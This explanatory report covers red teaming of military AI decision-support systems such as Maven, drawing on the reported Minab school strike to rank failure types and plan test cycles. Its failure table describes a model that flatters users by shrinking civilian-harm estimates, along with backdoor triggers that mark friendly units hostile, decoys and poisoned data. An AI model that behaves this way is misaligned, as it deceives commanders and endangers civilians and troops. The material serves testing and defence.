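# Red Teaming AI Decision-Support Systems Within Military Operations

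## AI decision-support systems, red teams and the cycles of military operations

An AI decision-support system is software that uses AI to analyse information and give people recommendations, such as ranked targets or courses of action (possible plans that a staff puts before a commander for decision), without carrying them out itself. A red team is a group authorised to attack or challenge its own side's systems, plans or judgments to expose weaknesses. Armed forces now rely on decision-support systems to sort intelligence, choose targets and match weapons to them, and they change the software while it is in use. Red teaming such a system within military operations therefore means attacking and questioning it repeatedly, alongside the daily work of the headquarters that depends on it.

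*Not Oracles of the Battlefield* (Probasco, Burtell and colleagues, 2024) distinguishes decision support, which leaves the action to a person, from physical control, such as guiding a missile in its last seconds of flight. US policy draws a similar line. Directive 3000.09, the Pentagon's main rule on autonomous weapons, does not cover software that ranks targets for a person to approve (Rosen and Anderson-Samways, *AI Decision Support Systems*). Rosen and Anderson-Samways reject the presumption behind that gap, that human approval preserves human judgment, because the software has already determined which options the officer sees. If they are right, testing the software alone misses failures in the decisions officers make with it.

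### One recommendation, from sensor to approval

The best-documented example is the Maven Smart System, which Palantir builds for the US military. It combines intelligence feeds in one map-based display. At US Central Command (CENTCOM), the headquarters for the Middle East, it drew on 179 data sources in 2024, according to CSIS's *What Is Maven Smart System, and What Does It Do?*. The table follows one possible target through a system of this kind. It combines the CSIS description with the illustrative case in Rosen and Anderson-Samways and the six-step targeting process in Defense One's *What the Claude AI chatbot really does for CENTCOM* (2026). In practice, staffs merge and reorder these steps.

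| Step | What the software supplies | Who checks it |
|---|---|---|
| Detection | A box around an object in satellite or drone imagery, with a label | An imagery analyst accepts or rejects the label |
| Fusion | Links to intercepts, radar and reports; a place on a ranked list, with sources and a confidence level | A targeting analyst reads the sources; intelligence staff keep the target database and the "no-strike" list of sites such as schools |
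| Vetting | The stored intelligence on the site | Intelligence staff re-examine its accuracy; in US practice this step is optional |
| Weapon pairing | Available aircraft or missiles, ranked by time, distance and fuel | A weaponeer, the specialist who matches munitions to targets |
| Legal review | An estimate of harm to nearby civilians and buildings | A military lawyer advises the commander |
| Approval | A course of action joining target, weapon and timing | The commander approves or refuses; operations staff write the order |

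Six checks protect a headquarters only to the extent that the people making them have different information. On 28 February 2026, the first day of the US war with Iran, a Tomahawk missile struck an elementary school in the town of Minab. *Deadly Iran school strike casts shadow over Pentagon’s AI targeting push* (Livingstone, 2026) reports at least 168 dead, citing UN and Iranian officials. The building had once belonged to the naval compound next door. An analyst noticed the change in 2019 but recorded it in a tool with no link to the official target database, according to a Los Angeles Times investigation summarised in The Decoder's *The US military used AI to pick thousands of targets*. Staff reviewed the building several times afterwards, but nobody corrected the database entry. It is unclear whether anyone ran the optional vetting step. The Pentagon has not published its full inquiry,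 and officials initially blamed human error rather than new technology. Either way, another reviewer relying on the same database would probably have passed the wrong entry too.

Public accounts also disagree about which component makes which recommendations. During the campaign, Maven's language model was Anthropic's Claude. Defense One describes Claude as an interface that coordinates Maven's other modules and does not itself propose targets. Klare (2026), in *AI Plays Major Role in the War on Iran*, writes that commanders can use the combined system to generate target lists and rank them by strategic importance. A red team has to find out which component recommends what in its own installation before it can decide what to attack.

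### How much militaries use these systems

Most accounts of the campaign repeat the figure of 1,000 targets in the first 24 hours, but what it counts has changed from one account to another. Citing a Washington Post article of 4 March, Kane and Chaudhry (2026) write in *AI and the Risks of Tearing Down an Old System* that CENTCOM used Claude through Maven to "generate and prioritize roughly 1,000 targets" in that time. The Decoder's summary of the Post's reporting says the system suggested hundreds of targets, with coordinates and an order of priority, while US forces struck roughly 1,000. The Brennan Center, a law and policy institute, also puts the AI recommendations in the hundreds.

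The larger figure matches the number of targets struck on the first day, which Defense One's *First 24 hours of Trump's war on Iran, by the numbers* (2026) puts at more than 1,000, based on the military's statements. IANS's *US reveals scale of multi-domain Iran strikes* quotes General Dan Caine, chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff, on the months and in some cases years of planning against that target set. Most likely, Maven proposed hundreds of targets, US forces struck more than 1,000, and much of the list existed before the war.

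The later totals are firmer. CENTCOM's *Operation Epic Fury Fact Sheet* (2026) counts more than 13,000 targets struck by 6 April, or about 340 a day over 38 days. The Pentagon's chief AI officer has said that Maven supported that whole effort, though neither he nor the fact sheet gives the share of targets that began as a software recommendation. Maven's use has since spread well beyond one theatre. Every US combatant command uses it, according to Defense One's *Maven is becoming the Pentagon’s everything app* (2026). Terrill's *US Marine Corps makes Maven available service-wide* (2026) reports that the Marine Corps opened it to all its units in October 2026.

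### Two practices under one name

Red teaming covers two practices that find different problems. Adversary emulation imitates an enemy's attacks on a system, while assumption testing challenges the reasoning and premises of one's own plans. Majumdar, Pendleton and Gupta (2025), in *Red Teaming AI Red Teaming*, trace the name to a Prussian war game of 1812 in which red pieces stood for the enemy. They complain that AI developers still look for flaws in models but have largely dropped the critical thinking about everything around the model.

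An adversary-emulation team working against a targeting tool might feed it false sensor data, set out decoys for a satellite to photograph, or plant an invented report in a source that the tool reads. It can find out how an enemy could move a target up or down the list, and whether the staff would notice. It is poorly suited to finding failures that no enemy caused, and on the public evidence, Minab was one of these. An assumption-testing team would have asked how old the image behind the entry was, which database the staff believed to be current, and who would be told if a building's use changed. It could ask those questions without access to the model. But it would take physical testing, not questions, to discover that a certain pattern of netting makes the vision model mistake a lorry for a missile launcher.

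Benchmarks, penetration tests and wargames overlap with red teaming but do not replace it. A benchmark is a fixed set of questions with known answers that developers use to score a model. Kane and Chaudhry cite one, HalluLens, on which leading models invented answers to between 27 and 85 percent of short factual questions. Such scores help a buyer compare models, but the questions are not the headquarters' own, and no opponent rewrites them to exploit the model's errors. A penetration test looks for technical ways into a computer system, usually within an agreed scope. An enemy may not need to break in, because the tool will take in whatever its sensors see. A wargame sets players against one another to explore how a conflict could unfold. It may reveal a software fault by accident, but its purpose is to examine the players' decisions. A red team can use any of these methods to produce findings,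 which are weaknesses that the team has demonstrated and recorded.

### The cycles that testing has to fit

A headquarters works in cycles of different lengths, and a red team that ignores them will deliver its findings too late or to the wrong meeting.

In the planning cycle, a commander asks for options, and the staff develop several courses of action and compare them. The commander picks one, and the staff turn it into orders and revise it as events change. A war plan can take years to write, as Caine's remark suggests, though changing it during fighting may take an afternoon.

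The targeting cycle is the repeated sequence of finding, checking, approving and striking targets, then assessing the results, which inform the search for the next targets. Klare describes Maven reviewing damage reports and producing a new target list within minutes, so an error in a damage report can lead to a mistaken target nomination the same day.

The battle rhythm, a headquarters' fixed daily and weekly schedule of meetings, reports and decisions, determines how much time people have to review a recommendation. If a nomination arrives ten minutes before the daily targeting meeting, they have ten minutes to review it, even if the written procedure allows more.

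Exercises are rehearsals with real staff and simulated or partly simulated events, and they recur over months. They are the easiest place to run an operational test, which is a test with real users under conditions close to those of actual use. The US 18th Airborne Corps used its Scarlet Dragon exercises of 2023 and 2024 for such tests. An assessment quoted by CSIS found that about 20 people using Maven could match the performance of a targeting cell from the 2003 Iraq war that had drawn on more than 2,000 people. This finding concerns output, so a commander cannot learn from it how many wrong targets 20 people would let through.

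In the software-release cycle, developers change a model or program, test the new version and deliver it to users. The release test is the set of tests a new version must pass before a unit uses it. Some changes bypass this cycle. Maven, for example, includes tools that let staff who cannot write code build their own functions and automated assistants, so a given section's workflow may differ from anything the vendor shipped.

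### Why one test before fielding goes out of date

Kane and Chaudhry argue that "test now, deploy forever" suited older military AI, which did one task and stayed fixed, but fails for generative models, which do many tasks and change constantly. The argument is sound, but it overstates how well this approach suited the older systems, because only the first of the four reasons why a test result expires requires the model to change.

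That first reason has become hard to avoid. Anthropic was the sole supplier of Maven's language model until its 2026 dispute with the Pentagon over limits on the use of Claude. The president then ordered federal agencies to stop using Claude within six months. On 1 May the Pentagon raised the number of AI vendors cleared for its most secret networks from one to eight, and its policy calls for new models to enter service within about a month of release. The model can change while the interface stays the same, and earlier test results then describe a model that is no longer in use.

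The data an AI system receives can change even when its software does not. Probasco and colleagues note that models for predicting shopping, traffic and supply chains began to fail in 2020, when the pandemic changed people's habits. They add that a model trained to find flooded buildings in images of Houston would not necessarily work in Germany or Russia. A headquarters changes its models' data in the same way when it moves its attention to a new region or connects a new sensor.

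Users also change after a system is tested. Maven had about 50,000 users in January 2026 and more than 100,000 by September, according to a Pentagon official cited in *More than 100K personnel use Maven Smart System* (Harper, 2026), so roughly half of them had no part in any test before 2026. Experienced users change as well, often developing automation bias, the tendency to accept a machine's output with too little checking. CENTCOM staff apparently expected Maven to spot stale or inconsistent intelligence, according to an account of the Minab inquiry in Outlook India's *Outdated Intelligence, Stale Imagery*. Palantir replied that it is not responsible for the underlying data or for identifying deficiencies in it. If that account is correct, the staff had come to rely on the software for a task that Palantir says is not its responsibility, and a test before fielding could hardly have found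 a habit that formed afterwards.

Finally, the enemy adapts. A force under attack can see which of its sites the strikes hit and move, hide or build decoys accordingly. Rosen and Anderson-Samways give the example of a system that has learned to prefer decisions in line with existing doctrine and then meets an opponent using irregular tactics, which training data can hardly cover. The evidence for this reason is thinner than for the other three. It comes from experiments and reasoning about incentives, and the Minab case involved no known deception.

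Testing before fielding is still useful because it catches faults present from the start and provides a baseline for later tests. CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, recommends adding a continuous certification cycle, in which units that use AI decision-support systems requalify at regular intervals. The length of the interval should depend on how fast recommendations arrive and how many people check them.

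### The invented headquarters

In a hypothetical example, a headquarters uses an AI decision-support system that nominates 200 targets a day. Ten reviewers each work ten hours a day, for a total of 100 reviewer-hours. That allows 30 minutes per nomination if one reviewer handles each nomination and the reviewers do nothing else. If the commander wants two people to examine every nomination separately, each reviewer has 15 minutes per nomination. Any time reviewers spend on a red team's test comes out of the same 100 hours.

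The vendor updates the model every 30 days, so at 200 nominations a day, each version produces 6,000 nominations before the next one replaces it. If a new version introduces a fault that spoils one nomination in 200, the reviewers will receive one bad nomination a day on average, and 30 over the life of the version. A red team that needs ten days to test the update will report after the system has produced 2,000 nominations, about ten of them bad. A yearly test would examine one version in twelve.

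## Deciding which failures to look for

A red team cannot look for every possible failure. The National Academies' *AI Technical Risks Under Operational Conditions* (2023), a study for the US Air Force, calls it intractable to test a model against every possible trigger for a hidden behaviour. The invented headquarters also receives a new model every 30 days, so its red team starts from the mission, specifically the decisions the commander has to get right, and works back to a short list of errors that could spoil them.

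### From a mission to a testable failure

The team picks one decision of a kind the mission depends on and traces it from the first piece of data to the commander's approval. At the invented headquarters, this could be last week's strike on a warehouse. The team would collect the warehouse's database entry, the date of its newest image, its place on the ranked list and the time each reviewer spent on it.

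The trace should follow what people did, because a written procedure may include checks that nobody made. *Inside the U.S. 'kill chain' that destroyed an Iranian school* (2026), a Bloomberg investigation published by the Los Angeles Times, reports that before the Iran war, staff used Maven to finish in minutes much of the target-list preparation that had once taken hours. The Pentagon had cut CENTCOM's civilian-harm team from ten people to one. Reviews by that team had become routine, so a diagram copied from earlier practice would have included one, but nobody from the team reviewed the Minab site.

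Every record in the trace also needs an owner. The US Defense Intelligence Agency (DIA) keeps a database that gives each potential target a number and an agency responsible for updating it. A person familiar with the process told the Washington Post that the responsible agency for the Minab site was probably either CENTCOM's intelligence staff or the DIA itself (*Iranian school was on U.S. target list*, carried by The Philadelphia Inquirer, 2026). If headquarters staff cannot say who must correct an entry, the team has found a candidate failure before testing the software.

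At each step the team then asks which wrong outputs would change the decision. Many would not. If the available aircraft can reach only the first 30 targets, swapping numbers 40 and 41 makes no difference, but moving a wrongly listed clinic from 31 to 30 could kill people. A missing output can also matter. The CENTCOM staff who counted on Maven to spot stale intelligence could have taken the lack of a flag to mean that the data was current.

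The next step is to identify the cause, since one wrong output can have several possible causes. A system might label a building a barracks because the entry is old, because the enemy parked dummy vehicles outside, or because someone tampered with the training images. The National Academies study defines "AI corruption" broadly, to include both an enemy breaking into a server and fog distorting a sensor. That definition suits a commander, who faces the same wrong strike either way. But the red team has to separate the causes, because newer images would correct the old entry without fixing the tampered model.

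Finally, the team writes the failure as a claim that a test could disprove. "The model may be unreliable" is too vague to test. A usable version would be "When the newest image of a fixed site is more than two years old, the system nominates the site without a warning, and the reviewer approves it without checking the date." The team can build that case, run it and record whether the system and the reviewer each behave as the claim predicts.

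### Types of failure

The table draws mainly on the failure types in the memo by Rosen and Anderson-Samways and on the National Academies study. Some of the military examples come from the memo, and the others are invented.

| Failure | How it arises | Military example |
|---|---|---|
| Enemy manipulation | The enemy alters what the sensors collect during operations | False radar signals make an empty field look like an air-defence site |
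| Poisoned or outdated data | Someone corrupts the data, or the world changes and the records do not | A database still lists a barracks that has become a clinic |
| Hidden behaviour with a trigger | Someone tampers with the model so that it works normally until a chosen signal appears | The model labels allied vehicles as hostile when a certain marking is in view |
| Wrong objective | Training rewards something close to what the commander wants, but different from it | Lorries that are easy to confirm rise above a command post that is hard to confirm |
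| Telling users what they want to hear | The model's answers follow the user's apparent wishes | The estimate of civilian harm shrinks when an accurate one would complicate the mission |
| Lean towards escalation | The model gives tactical gain too much weight against political consequences | After a border shooting, every course of action includes strikes on the other side's bases |
| Overreliance by staff | People stop checking the output for themselves | A reviewer approves the top ten nominations without opening their sources |

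Training data can become outdated through slow, unremarkable changes. The National Academies study lists dirt on a sensor, a changing landscape and an update to the sensor's software, any of which can make incoming data differ from the training data. A model trained without images taken below freezing will be inaccurate in such weather, and models cannot reliably detect when an input is unlike their training data. The team therefore cannot rely on a low confidence score to reveal the problem.

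A wrong objective is hard to see in any single recommendation. Every lorry on the list may be a real military lorry, so a reviewer who checks each one will approve them all. The fault appears only when someone compares many lists with what the commander asked for. Testing for flattering answers also requires a comparison. The team can submit the same strike twice, once with a note that the commander is keen on it and once without, and see whether the harm estimate changes.

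The evidence for these types of failure is uneven. Rosen and Anderson-Samways write that researchers have observed the technical failures in experiments with advanced models, and that these could plausibly affect military operations. The evidence for escalation comes from simulated crises. The National Academies study cautions that ordinary weaknesses in software and networks frequently matter more than attacks aimed at the AI. Spending a month looking for hidden triggers is therefore a poor choice if an outsider could log in with a stolen password.

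### Failures that have occurred in operations

The fullest official findings concern a system that did not use machine learning. During the 2003 invasion of Iraq, US Patriot air-defence batteries shot down a British Tornado and a US Navy F/A-18, killing three airmen. The British Ministry of Defence's inquiry into the Tornado found that the Patriot software had classified the aircraft as an anti-radiation missile, which homes in on radars. The classification rules covered such missiles from around the world, though they could have been limited to the threat expected from Iraq. The battery received no signal identifying the Tornado as friendly. The inquiry thought a fault aboard the aircraft probably explained this, but could not prove it. The battery also lacked the communications equipment that would have given it a wider picture of the air traffic. Its crew had about a minute to decide and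 had been trained to trust the system.

In *Patriot System Performance* (2005), the Defense Science Board, a panel that advises the Pentagon, also criticised the reliance on automatic operation. It noted that the identification equipment had performed poorly in many training exercises without this leading to a lasting fix. It also noted that coalition aircraft flew about 41,000 sorties near some 60 Patriot units, which gave the units millions of opportunities to misjudge a friendly aircraft. With that many opportunities, even a tiny error rate could produce a death, so a team should estimate how often a failure could occur over a whole campaign as well as how often it occurs per decision.

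Little public evidence exists on Maven's accuracy. Katrina Manson of Bloomberg reported in *AI Warfare Is Already Here* (2024) that people in the 18th Airborne Corps correctly identified a tank 84 percent of the time, while Maven did so about 60 percent of the time, and less than 30 percent in snow. The weak part here was image recognition itself. The figures predate the model changes of the past two years, and no comparable public figure seems to exist for the version used in Iran. They also don't show how often the software labels something a tank when it is not one. Targeting officers need that number most, so a headquarters has to measure it on its own images.

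The error at Minab began long before any model processed the site. Walls had separated the school from the naval base since about 2015, and a satellite image from 2018 shows a football pitch and play markings. CENTCOM officers nevertheless built the strike coordinates from outdated DIA data, according to New York Times reporting cited in Human Rights Watch's *Iran* (2026). The Decoder reports that US target data on Syria in the mid-2010s was also sometimes 10 or 20 years old, and that the central target database, built in the 1980s, still depends heavily on manual entry. Its automated replacement is years behind schedule.

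Reports differ on whether anyone received a warning. Bloomberg's sources describe staff waiting for Maven to supply one. *US officers ignored intelligence alerts before fatal school strike in Iran* (Aydogan, 2026) relays a CNN account in which the Pentagon's target-development platform flagged old records and commanders set the flags aside. Analysts had updated mobile and more dangerous sites first, which left fixed sites largely unverified. Two of CNN's sources attributed the commanders' decision to "expediency", according to Straight Arrow News' *US commanders ignored warnings before approving strike that hit Iranian school*. Both accounts could be true if the flags appeared in one tool while staff were working in another. A red team would need separate tests for whether a warning reaches the person deciding and whether that person then stops.

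Bloomberg's sources in the inquiry said that the site entered Maven with its old military classification, that it appeared among the recommended first-day targets, and that some staff relied too much on the software. On that account, AI carried forward an existing error and overreliance on it contributed to the strike, but the account does not show that a model misidentified a school as a base. Palantir says there is no evidence that its software was at fault. In March, a former senior defence official cautioned the Washington Post against assuming that Maven was involved at all, since the building was probably on an older target list. Maven could still have been involved, because it can rank targets that people listed years earlier.

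Even the reason for striking the building remains in dispute. In the first weeks, one person told the Washington Post that the military had identified it as a factory, while another said an arms depot was among the targets in the same area. According to The Straits Times' *UN mission finds grounds to believe US committed war crimes in Iran*, a UN fact-finding mission later concluded that the United States had acted on intelligence suggesting that a senior Iranian commander was at the site, without adequately verifying it. The mission judged the conduct reckless rather than merely negligent. If a tip about a commander prompted the strike, correcting the database might not have prevented it, so a red team should also test how staff verify urgent new intelligence.

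The Pentagon could settle some of this but has not. In mid-July its leaders had yet to order the standard intelligence review of the strike, according to CNN reporting in Egypt Independent's *US military hasn’t conducted standard review of intelligence tied to strike* (2026). By October senior officials intended to hold back the full report until after the November midterm elections at the earliest, according to The Straits Times' *Pentagon plans to hold report on Iran school strike past November midterms*. Red teams at other headquarters need not wait for the report. In an afternoon, they can ask their own staff the questions that Senator Kaine put to the defence secretary in his office's *Letter to SecDef on Minab Strikes* (2026): what formal procedures analysts have for reporting concerns about a target, and how the military reviews a target after someone raises one.

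These cases are a strong reason to look for outdated data, poor recognition and overreliance. They do not show that poisoning and hidden triggers are rare, because an enemy who had planted a trigger would keep quiet about it, and a force that found one would probably classify the discovery.

### Grading the candidates

The red team grades each remaining failure on four points. Harm is the worst credible result if nobody intervenes. Likelihood is the number of times the failure is expected to occur during the life of one model version, because a number is easier to check than a word such as "occasional". Ease of detection is the share of cases that existing checks stop before a strike. Reversibility is how much the headquarters can undo afterwards, and the last moment someone can call off the strike.

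Engineers use a similar method called failure mode and effects analysis. In its common form, they score severity, frequency and difficulty of detection from 1 to 10 and multiply the scores. A headquarters should avoid multiplying them, because a rare strike on friendly troops (severity 10, frequency 1) could tie with a daily spelling mistake in a place name (severity 1, frequency 10) if both are equally hard to detect. It is safer to group the severe and irreversible failures first, then compare how often each is likely to cause harm.

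The team at the hypothetical headquarters has three candidate failures to look for. The numbers below are invented, and in practice most would start as guesses that the team would later replace with test results.

| Failure | Harm | Likelihood | Ease of detection | Reversibility |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stale entry in the target database | A strike on civilians | 4 nominations a day | Reviewers stop 3 of the 4 | None after impact |
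| Decoy nominated as a missile launcher | A wasted missile; the real launcher survives | 2 nominations a day | Reviewers stop 1 of the 2 | Partial: the force can strike again |
| Hidden trigger that marks friendly units as hostile | Repeated strikes on friendly troops | 1 chance in 1,000 per model version | Checks stop none before the first strike | None after impact |

The stale entry looks the least alarming, because most outdated records concern sites that are still military or now empty. Reviewers miss one nomination based on a stale entry each day, or 30 over the 30-day life of a model version. If one in 50 of those sites is now civilian and the commander approves every nomination, the headquarters should expect 0.6 strikes on civilian sites per version, or about seven a year.

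The trigger would do far more harm on the day it fired. Suppose it caused 20 strikes on friendly units before anyone shut the system down. With a 1 in 1,000 chance per version, the expected number of wrong strikes is 0.02 per version, a thirtieth of the figure for stale entries. Nobody knows the true chance, so the team should work out how high it would have to be to change the order. At 3 in 100 per version, the two failures would have the same expected number of wrong strikes. An intelligence report that an enemy had gained access to the vendor's training data could justify an estimate that high, and the team would then grade the failures again.

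The decoy wastes about 30 missiles per version. Although it causes the headquarters some loss every day, it ranks below the stale entry because the force can replace missiles. It would rank higher if the force were running out of them.

So the team tests the stale entry first. It draws 100 entries for fixed sites at random and compares each with a recent image. At 30 minutes an entry, this takes 50 hours, or half of one day's reviewing time. If the team's guess is right, about five entries will be wrong. The trigger stays on the list, but with a different test, because the team is unlikely to find the right signal by trial and error. Following the approach in the National Academies study, the team plants its own trigger in an isolated copy of the system and checks whether the monitoring software notices the change in behaviour. It also counts how many bad nominations pass before someone shuts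 the copy down. If five pass instead of 20, the expected harm from a real trigger falls by three-quarters, even though the team still doesn't know whether one exists.

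## Fitting the red team into planning, targeting and software-release cycles

The hypothetical headquarters needs 50 hours to check 100 database entries for stale records. The result starts to go out of date the next day, because buildings change use and the vendor is already preparing another model. The red team therefore has to decide when to repeat each test. *Moving Beyond Pilot Programs to Codify and Expand Continuous AI Benchmarking*, a policy memo from the Federation of American Scientists, notes that there is no consensus on how often to re-evaluate a model in use and recommends that the Pentagon study the question. Until someone does, a headquarters can repeat each test whenever something happens that could change its result.

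### Which test belongs to which cycle

A new model or software version needs a release test. The new version starts in a shadow run, a copy of the workflow whose outputs cannot reach operations, while the old version stays in use. The team gives both versions the same stored nominations, including every case that exposed an earlier weakness, and reviewers examine those where the outputs differ. This takes much less work than checking every answer, but it misses errors that both versions share, such as relying on the same outdated entry.

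The daily targeting cycle has room only for small checks. A team member can take a few of yesterday's nominations and find out how old the newest image was, which sources the reviewer opened and how long the review took. The team can also insert a recommendation it knows is wrong (a seeded error) to see whether staff stop it.

Plan reviews are the time to test assumptions. *Who Stress-Tests U.S. War Plans?* (Gerber, 2026) makes four proposals for reviving the practice, two of which concern timing. Gerber, a RAND researcher who served on CENTCOM's red team in 2012–2013, wants every plan review to include a mandatory audit of the plan's core assumptions, which staff would track from one review to the next. She also wants staff to reopen an assumption at once if forecasts turn sharply against it, for example if forecasters become much less confident that a partner army will hold. Where a plan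 relies on decision-support software, the audit should also cover assumptions about the software, such as that the no-strike list is current or that the satellite feed will still work on the third day of fighting.

The red team should run operational tests during exercises, where a wrong target nomination harms nobody. After a real operation, the team compares what the system recommended, what the reviewers knew and what the damage assessment found. This review should include strikes that went well, since a bad entry can turn out harmless by luck.

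### Events that cannot wait for the calendar

Some changes make earlier results unreliable at once. The table gives five of them, with the test to run first.

| Event | What earlier results no longer cover | First test |
|---|---|---|
| New model | The model's errors, and how staff respond to them | Release test in a shadow run |
| New theatre | Accuracy on local terrain, buildings and vehicles | Replay of recent local images that analysts have already labelled |
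| New data source | How much weight the system gives the source, and whether an enemy can plant reports in it | The same nominations with the source on and off |
| Near miss | The check that failed | Search of recent nominations for the same fault |
| Loss of a human check | The share of errors that staff stop | Seeded errors at the weakened step |

Maven went through the first of these in 2026. *DOD poised to move all classified AI workloads off Anthropic by October* (Vincent, 2026) quotes Emil Michael, the Pentagon's technology chief, as saying in September that all Maven work had moved to other models "months ago". Michael added that users liked the newer versions of ChatGPT much better than Claude and found xAI's Grok far faster than both. A commander cannot judge from popularity or speed how often a model gets a target wrong, and some users may prefer the model that agrees with them.

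A red team can react to a new model only if it hears about the change. The White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026), a June directive on AI in national security, requires agencies to ensure, by contract or other means, that no company can materially modify a system that forces depend on without the government's knowledge and approval. An approval is of little use to a team in the field if only Washington knows about it, so the headquarters should get the notice directly, with a date and a list of what changed.

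Staff are most likely to ignore near misses, because nothing bad happened. CSET recommends that each unit appoint a responsible-AI officer to document system flaws and user mistakes, much as the services already record mishaps. The red team can work from that log. The table's last row was added because cuts like those to CENTCOM's civilian-harm team before Minab can raise the risk even if the software stays the same.

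### Thirty days with a team of four

The headquarters and all the figures in this calendar are invented. Each of the four team members works 20 ten-hour days in every 30, which gives the team 800 hours. The ten reviewers together have 3,000 hours in the same period.

| Days | Work | Red-team hours | Reviewer hours |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1–3 | Release test: replay 600 stored nominations through the old and new versions | 90 | 20 |
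| Every day | Trace four of yesterday's nominations; place one seeded error | 60 | 15 |
| 4–6 | Compare 100 database entries with recent images | 50 | 0 |
| 7, 14, 21, 28 | Audit assumptions at the weekly plan review | 40 | 0 |
| 8–19 | Attack an isolated copy of the system with decoys, false reports and tampered data | 240 | 0 |
| 22–23 | Operational test during an exercise | 60 | 20 |
| 24–25 | Review of completed strikes and near misses | 40 | 5 |
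| 26–30 | Retest fixes and write up results | 100 | 0 |
| Any day | Reserve for unscheduled tests | 120 | 20 |
| **Total** | | **800** | **80** |

The release test comes first because every later day of use depends on it. If the new version has a fault that spoils one nomination in 200, a replay of 600 will contain three bad ones on average and has a 95 percent chance of containing at least one. These figures hold only if the stored cases resemble current ones, and someone still has to recognise the error. The 20 reviewer-hours are enough to examine 40 disagreements at 30 minutes each. If the versions disagree on several hundred cases, the team should hold the release until it understands why.

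The daily traces are much weaker at finding rare faults. Four traces a day cover 120 of the month's 6,000 nominations, and a fault that spoils one nomination in 200 has a 45 percent chance of appearing in that sample. The traces are better suited to finding common habits, such as approving a site without looking at the image date.

The attack campaign ends on day 19 so that the vendor has 11 days to act on the results before the next version arrives. The reserve covers one more release test and leaves 30 hours for smaller checks. Without it, the first new sensor would force the team to cancel the exercise. Even with the reserve, several models would overload this calendar, since three that each change monthly would need 270 hours of release tests, a third of the team's time. Michael calls the Pentagon's past dependence on one model a mistake, and he has a point. To use several without overloading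 the team, the commander could let one model produce nominations and restrict the others to lower-risk work such as summarising reports.

The whole programme takes 80 of the reviewers' 3,000 hours, an average of 48 seconds per nomination. The lost time is concentrated on exercise days, when reviewers lose ten hours and the time for each real nomination falls from 30 minutes to 27. If the targeting load is already heavy that week, the exercise should be rescheduled.

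### Certifying the unit as well as the software

A release test approves a version of the software but does not assess the people using it, such as a reviewer who arrived last week. CSET's continuous certification of units fills that gap. Operators involved in lethal operations would also take examinations matched to their role, and units would share performance data with data scientists and test specialists. Commanders would set when, where and under what circumstances staff may use the system.

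The hypothetical headquarters could issue certificates that last 90 days and renew them at every third exercise. A certificate would lapse early if four of the ten reviewers left, even if the model stayed the same. Targeting could then continue if the commander ordered two people to examine every nomination separately until the unit requalified.

Certification can become a formality. Gerber cites a 2024 finding by Data & Society, a research institute, that organisations often adopt red teaming "for optics". A unit that sees the same ten test cases every quarter will learn them, so each examination needs new ones, preferably from the latest near misses.

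Britain has put comparable duties into central policy. According to *Laying the Groundwork*, the UK Ministry of Defence's 2025 report on the work of its responsible-AI officers, the ministry published five ethical principles for AI in 2022 and followed them in 2024 with JSP 936, which sets more detailed defence-wide directives on dependable AI. There seems to be no public account of how often a British or NATO headquarters red-teams a decision-support system, so the American record is the main precedent.

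### Why command red teams lapsed and cyber red teams survived

After the 2003 invasion of Iraq, US commanders reviewed their planning failures. They had overestimated the Iraqi security forces and had not foreseen that purging members of Saddam Hussein's Baath party could feed an insurgency. In 2004 the Army founded the University of Foreign Military and Cultural Studies at Fort Leavenworth to teach planners to recognise bias and challenge assumptions. Gerber writes that within a decade many combatant commands had adopted similar methods. Joint doctrine came to encourage independent review by red teams, but support for the teams was already fading.

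Oren (2026), in *Maximize Your Returns*, reports that the Army defunded the school in October 2021 and moved its $2.5 million to other priorities. Many commands kept "red cells" that play the enemy but dropped the standing teams that questioned their own side's reasoning. Oren, an Army Reserve officer, searched the Army's personnel structure in September 2024 and found 235 red-team positions across the active Army, the National Guard and the Reserve. With the school gone, it is unclear how many of the people in those positions have red-team training.

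Gerber blames lack of time, lack of resources and dislike of being challenged. In 2013 her team questioned two assumptions in CENTCOM's plans: that Afghan forces could keep the Taliban from power, and that Bashar al-Assad's government in Syria would soon collapse. Both doubts proved justified, as the Taliban took Kabul in 2021 and Assad held on until December 2024. The planners acknowledged the doubts at the time, but they had no clear process for writing a contingency plan without an explicit order, and nobody required them to present the alternatives to decision-makers. This is one member's recollection of two correct judgments, and she does not say how often the team was wrong. Still, it suggests that the team's problem was less its analysis than the lack of a fixed point at which to deliver it.

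The Pentagon's cyber red teams have lasted longer. Congress directed the Pentagon's test office, the Director of Operational Test and Evaluation (DOT&E), to assess cyber defences during major exercises, and the programme began in fiscal year 2003. Because an exercise lasts a week or two and a real intruder may wait for months, the leaders of Strategic Command, Cyber Command and Pacific Command approved DOT&E's proposal in fiscal year 2014 for standing ground rules that let a red team operate against their networks all year. The team looks for a way in, stays hidden and moves through the network. DOT&E's *Cyber Assessment Program (CAP)*, a review of fiscal year 2023, describes how these teams then hand their access to the red team playing the enemy in an exercise, so that defenders face an opponent who is already inside.

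This work found vulnerabilities that short visits had missed. Federal News Network quotes the test office's conclusion that the year-round team helped Pacific Command find and fix critical vulnerabilities that "might have otherwise gone undetected". By fiscal year 2020 an Army office was running such operations for six combatant commands, and DOT&E records that they continued remotely through the pandemic. The wider programme assessed nine commands in 2023. DOT&E writes that commands "almost always" do better in later assessments, but the individual reports are classified, so outsiders cannot tell how large the gains are. The same review found that red teams generally succeeded once they got past the outer defences.

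Red teams have been constantly short of people. DOT&E conceded that in fiscal year 2021 their operations were more "part-time" than persistent because planners and operators were scarce. Two years later, the teams had lost many of their most experienced members. In 2011, the chairman of the Joint Chiefs directed commands to demonstrate that they could keep fighting while a red team attacked their systems, but DOT&E later found that such demonstrations had "yet to become routine".

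The cyber teams probably survived because they had a mandate from Congress, a budget outside the commands they tested and written permission to operate. The assumption-testing teams depended on each commander's interest. Cyber teams' results are also harder to dispute because it is clear whether a team got into the network, while people could argue about Assad's prospects for a decade. A red team for decision-support software can adapt the cyber teams' ground rules to specify which copies of the system it may attack, who knows about each test and who can stop one.

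### Who should run the tests

A headquarters has four main ways to organise the work.

| Form | Independence | Access | Knowledge of the mission | Cost to the command |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Permanent team in the command | Moderate; depends on whom it reports to | Daily access to the workflow, little to the inside of the model | High | High |
| Visiting central team | High | Wide, but for short periods | Low at first | Moderate |
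| Trained planners, no team | Low | Good for plans, poor for software | High | Low |
| Vendor's testers | Low | Best for the model, limited for classified operations | Low | Low |

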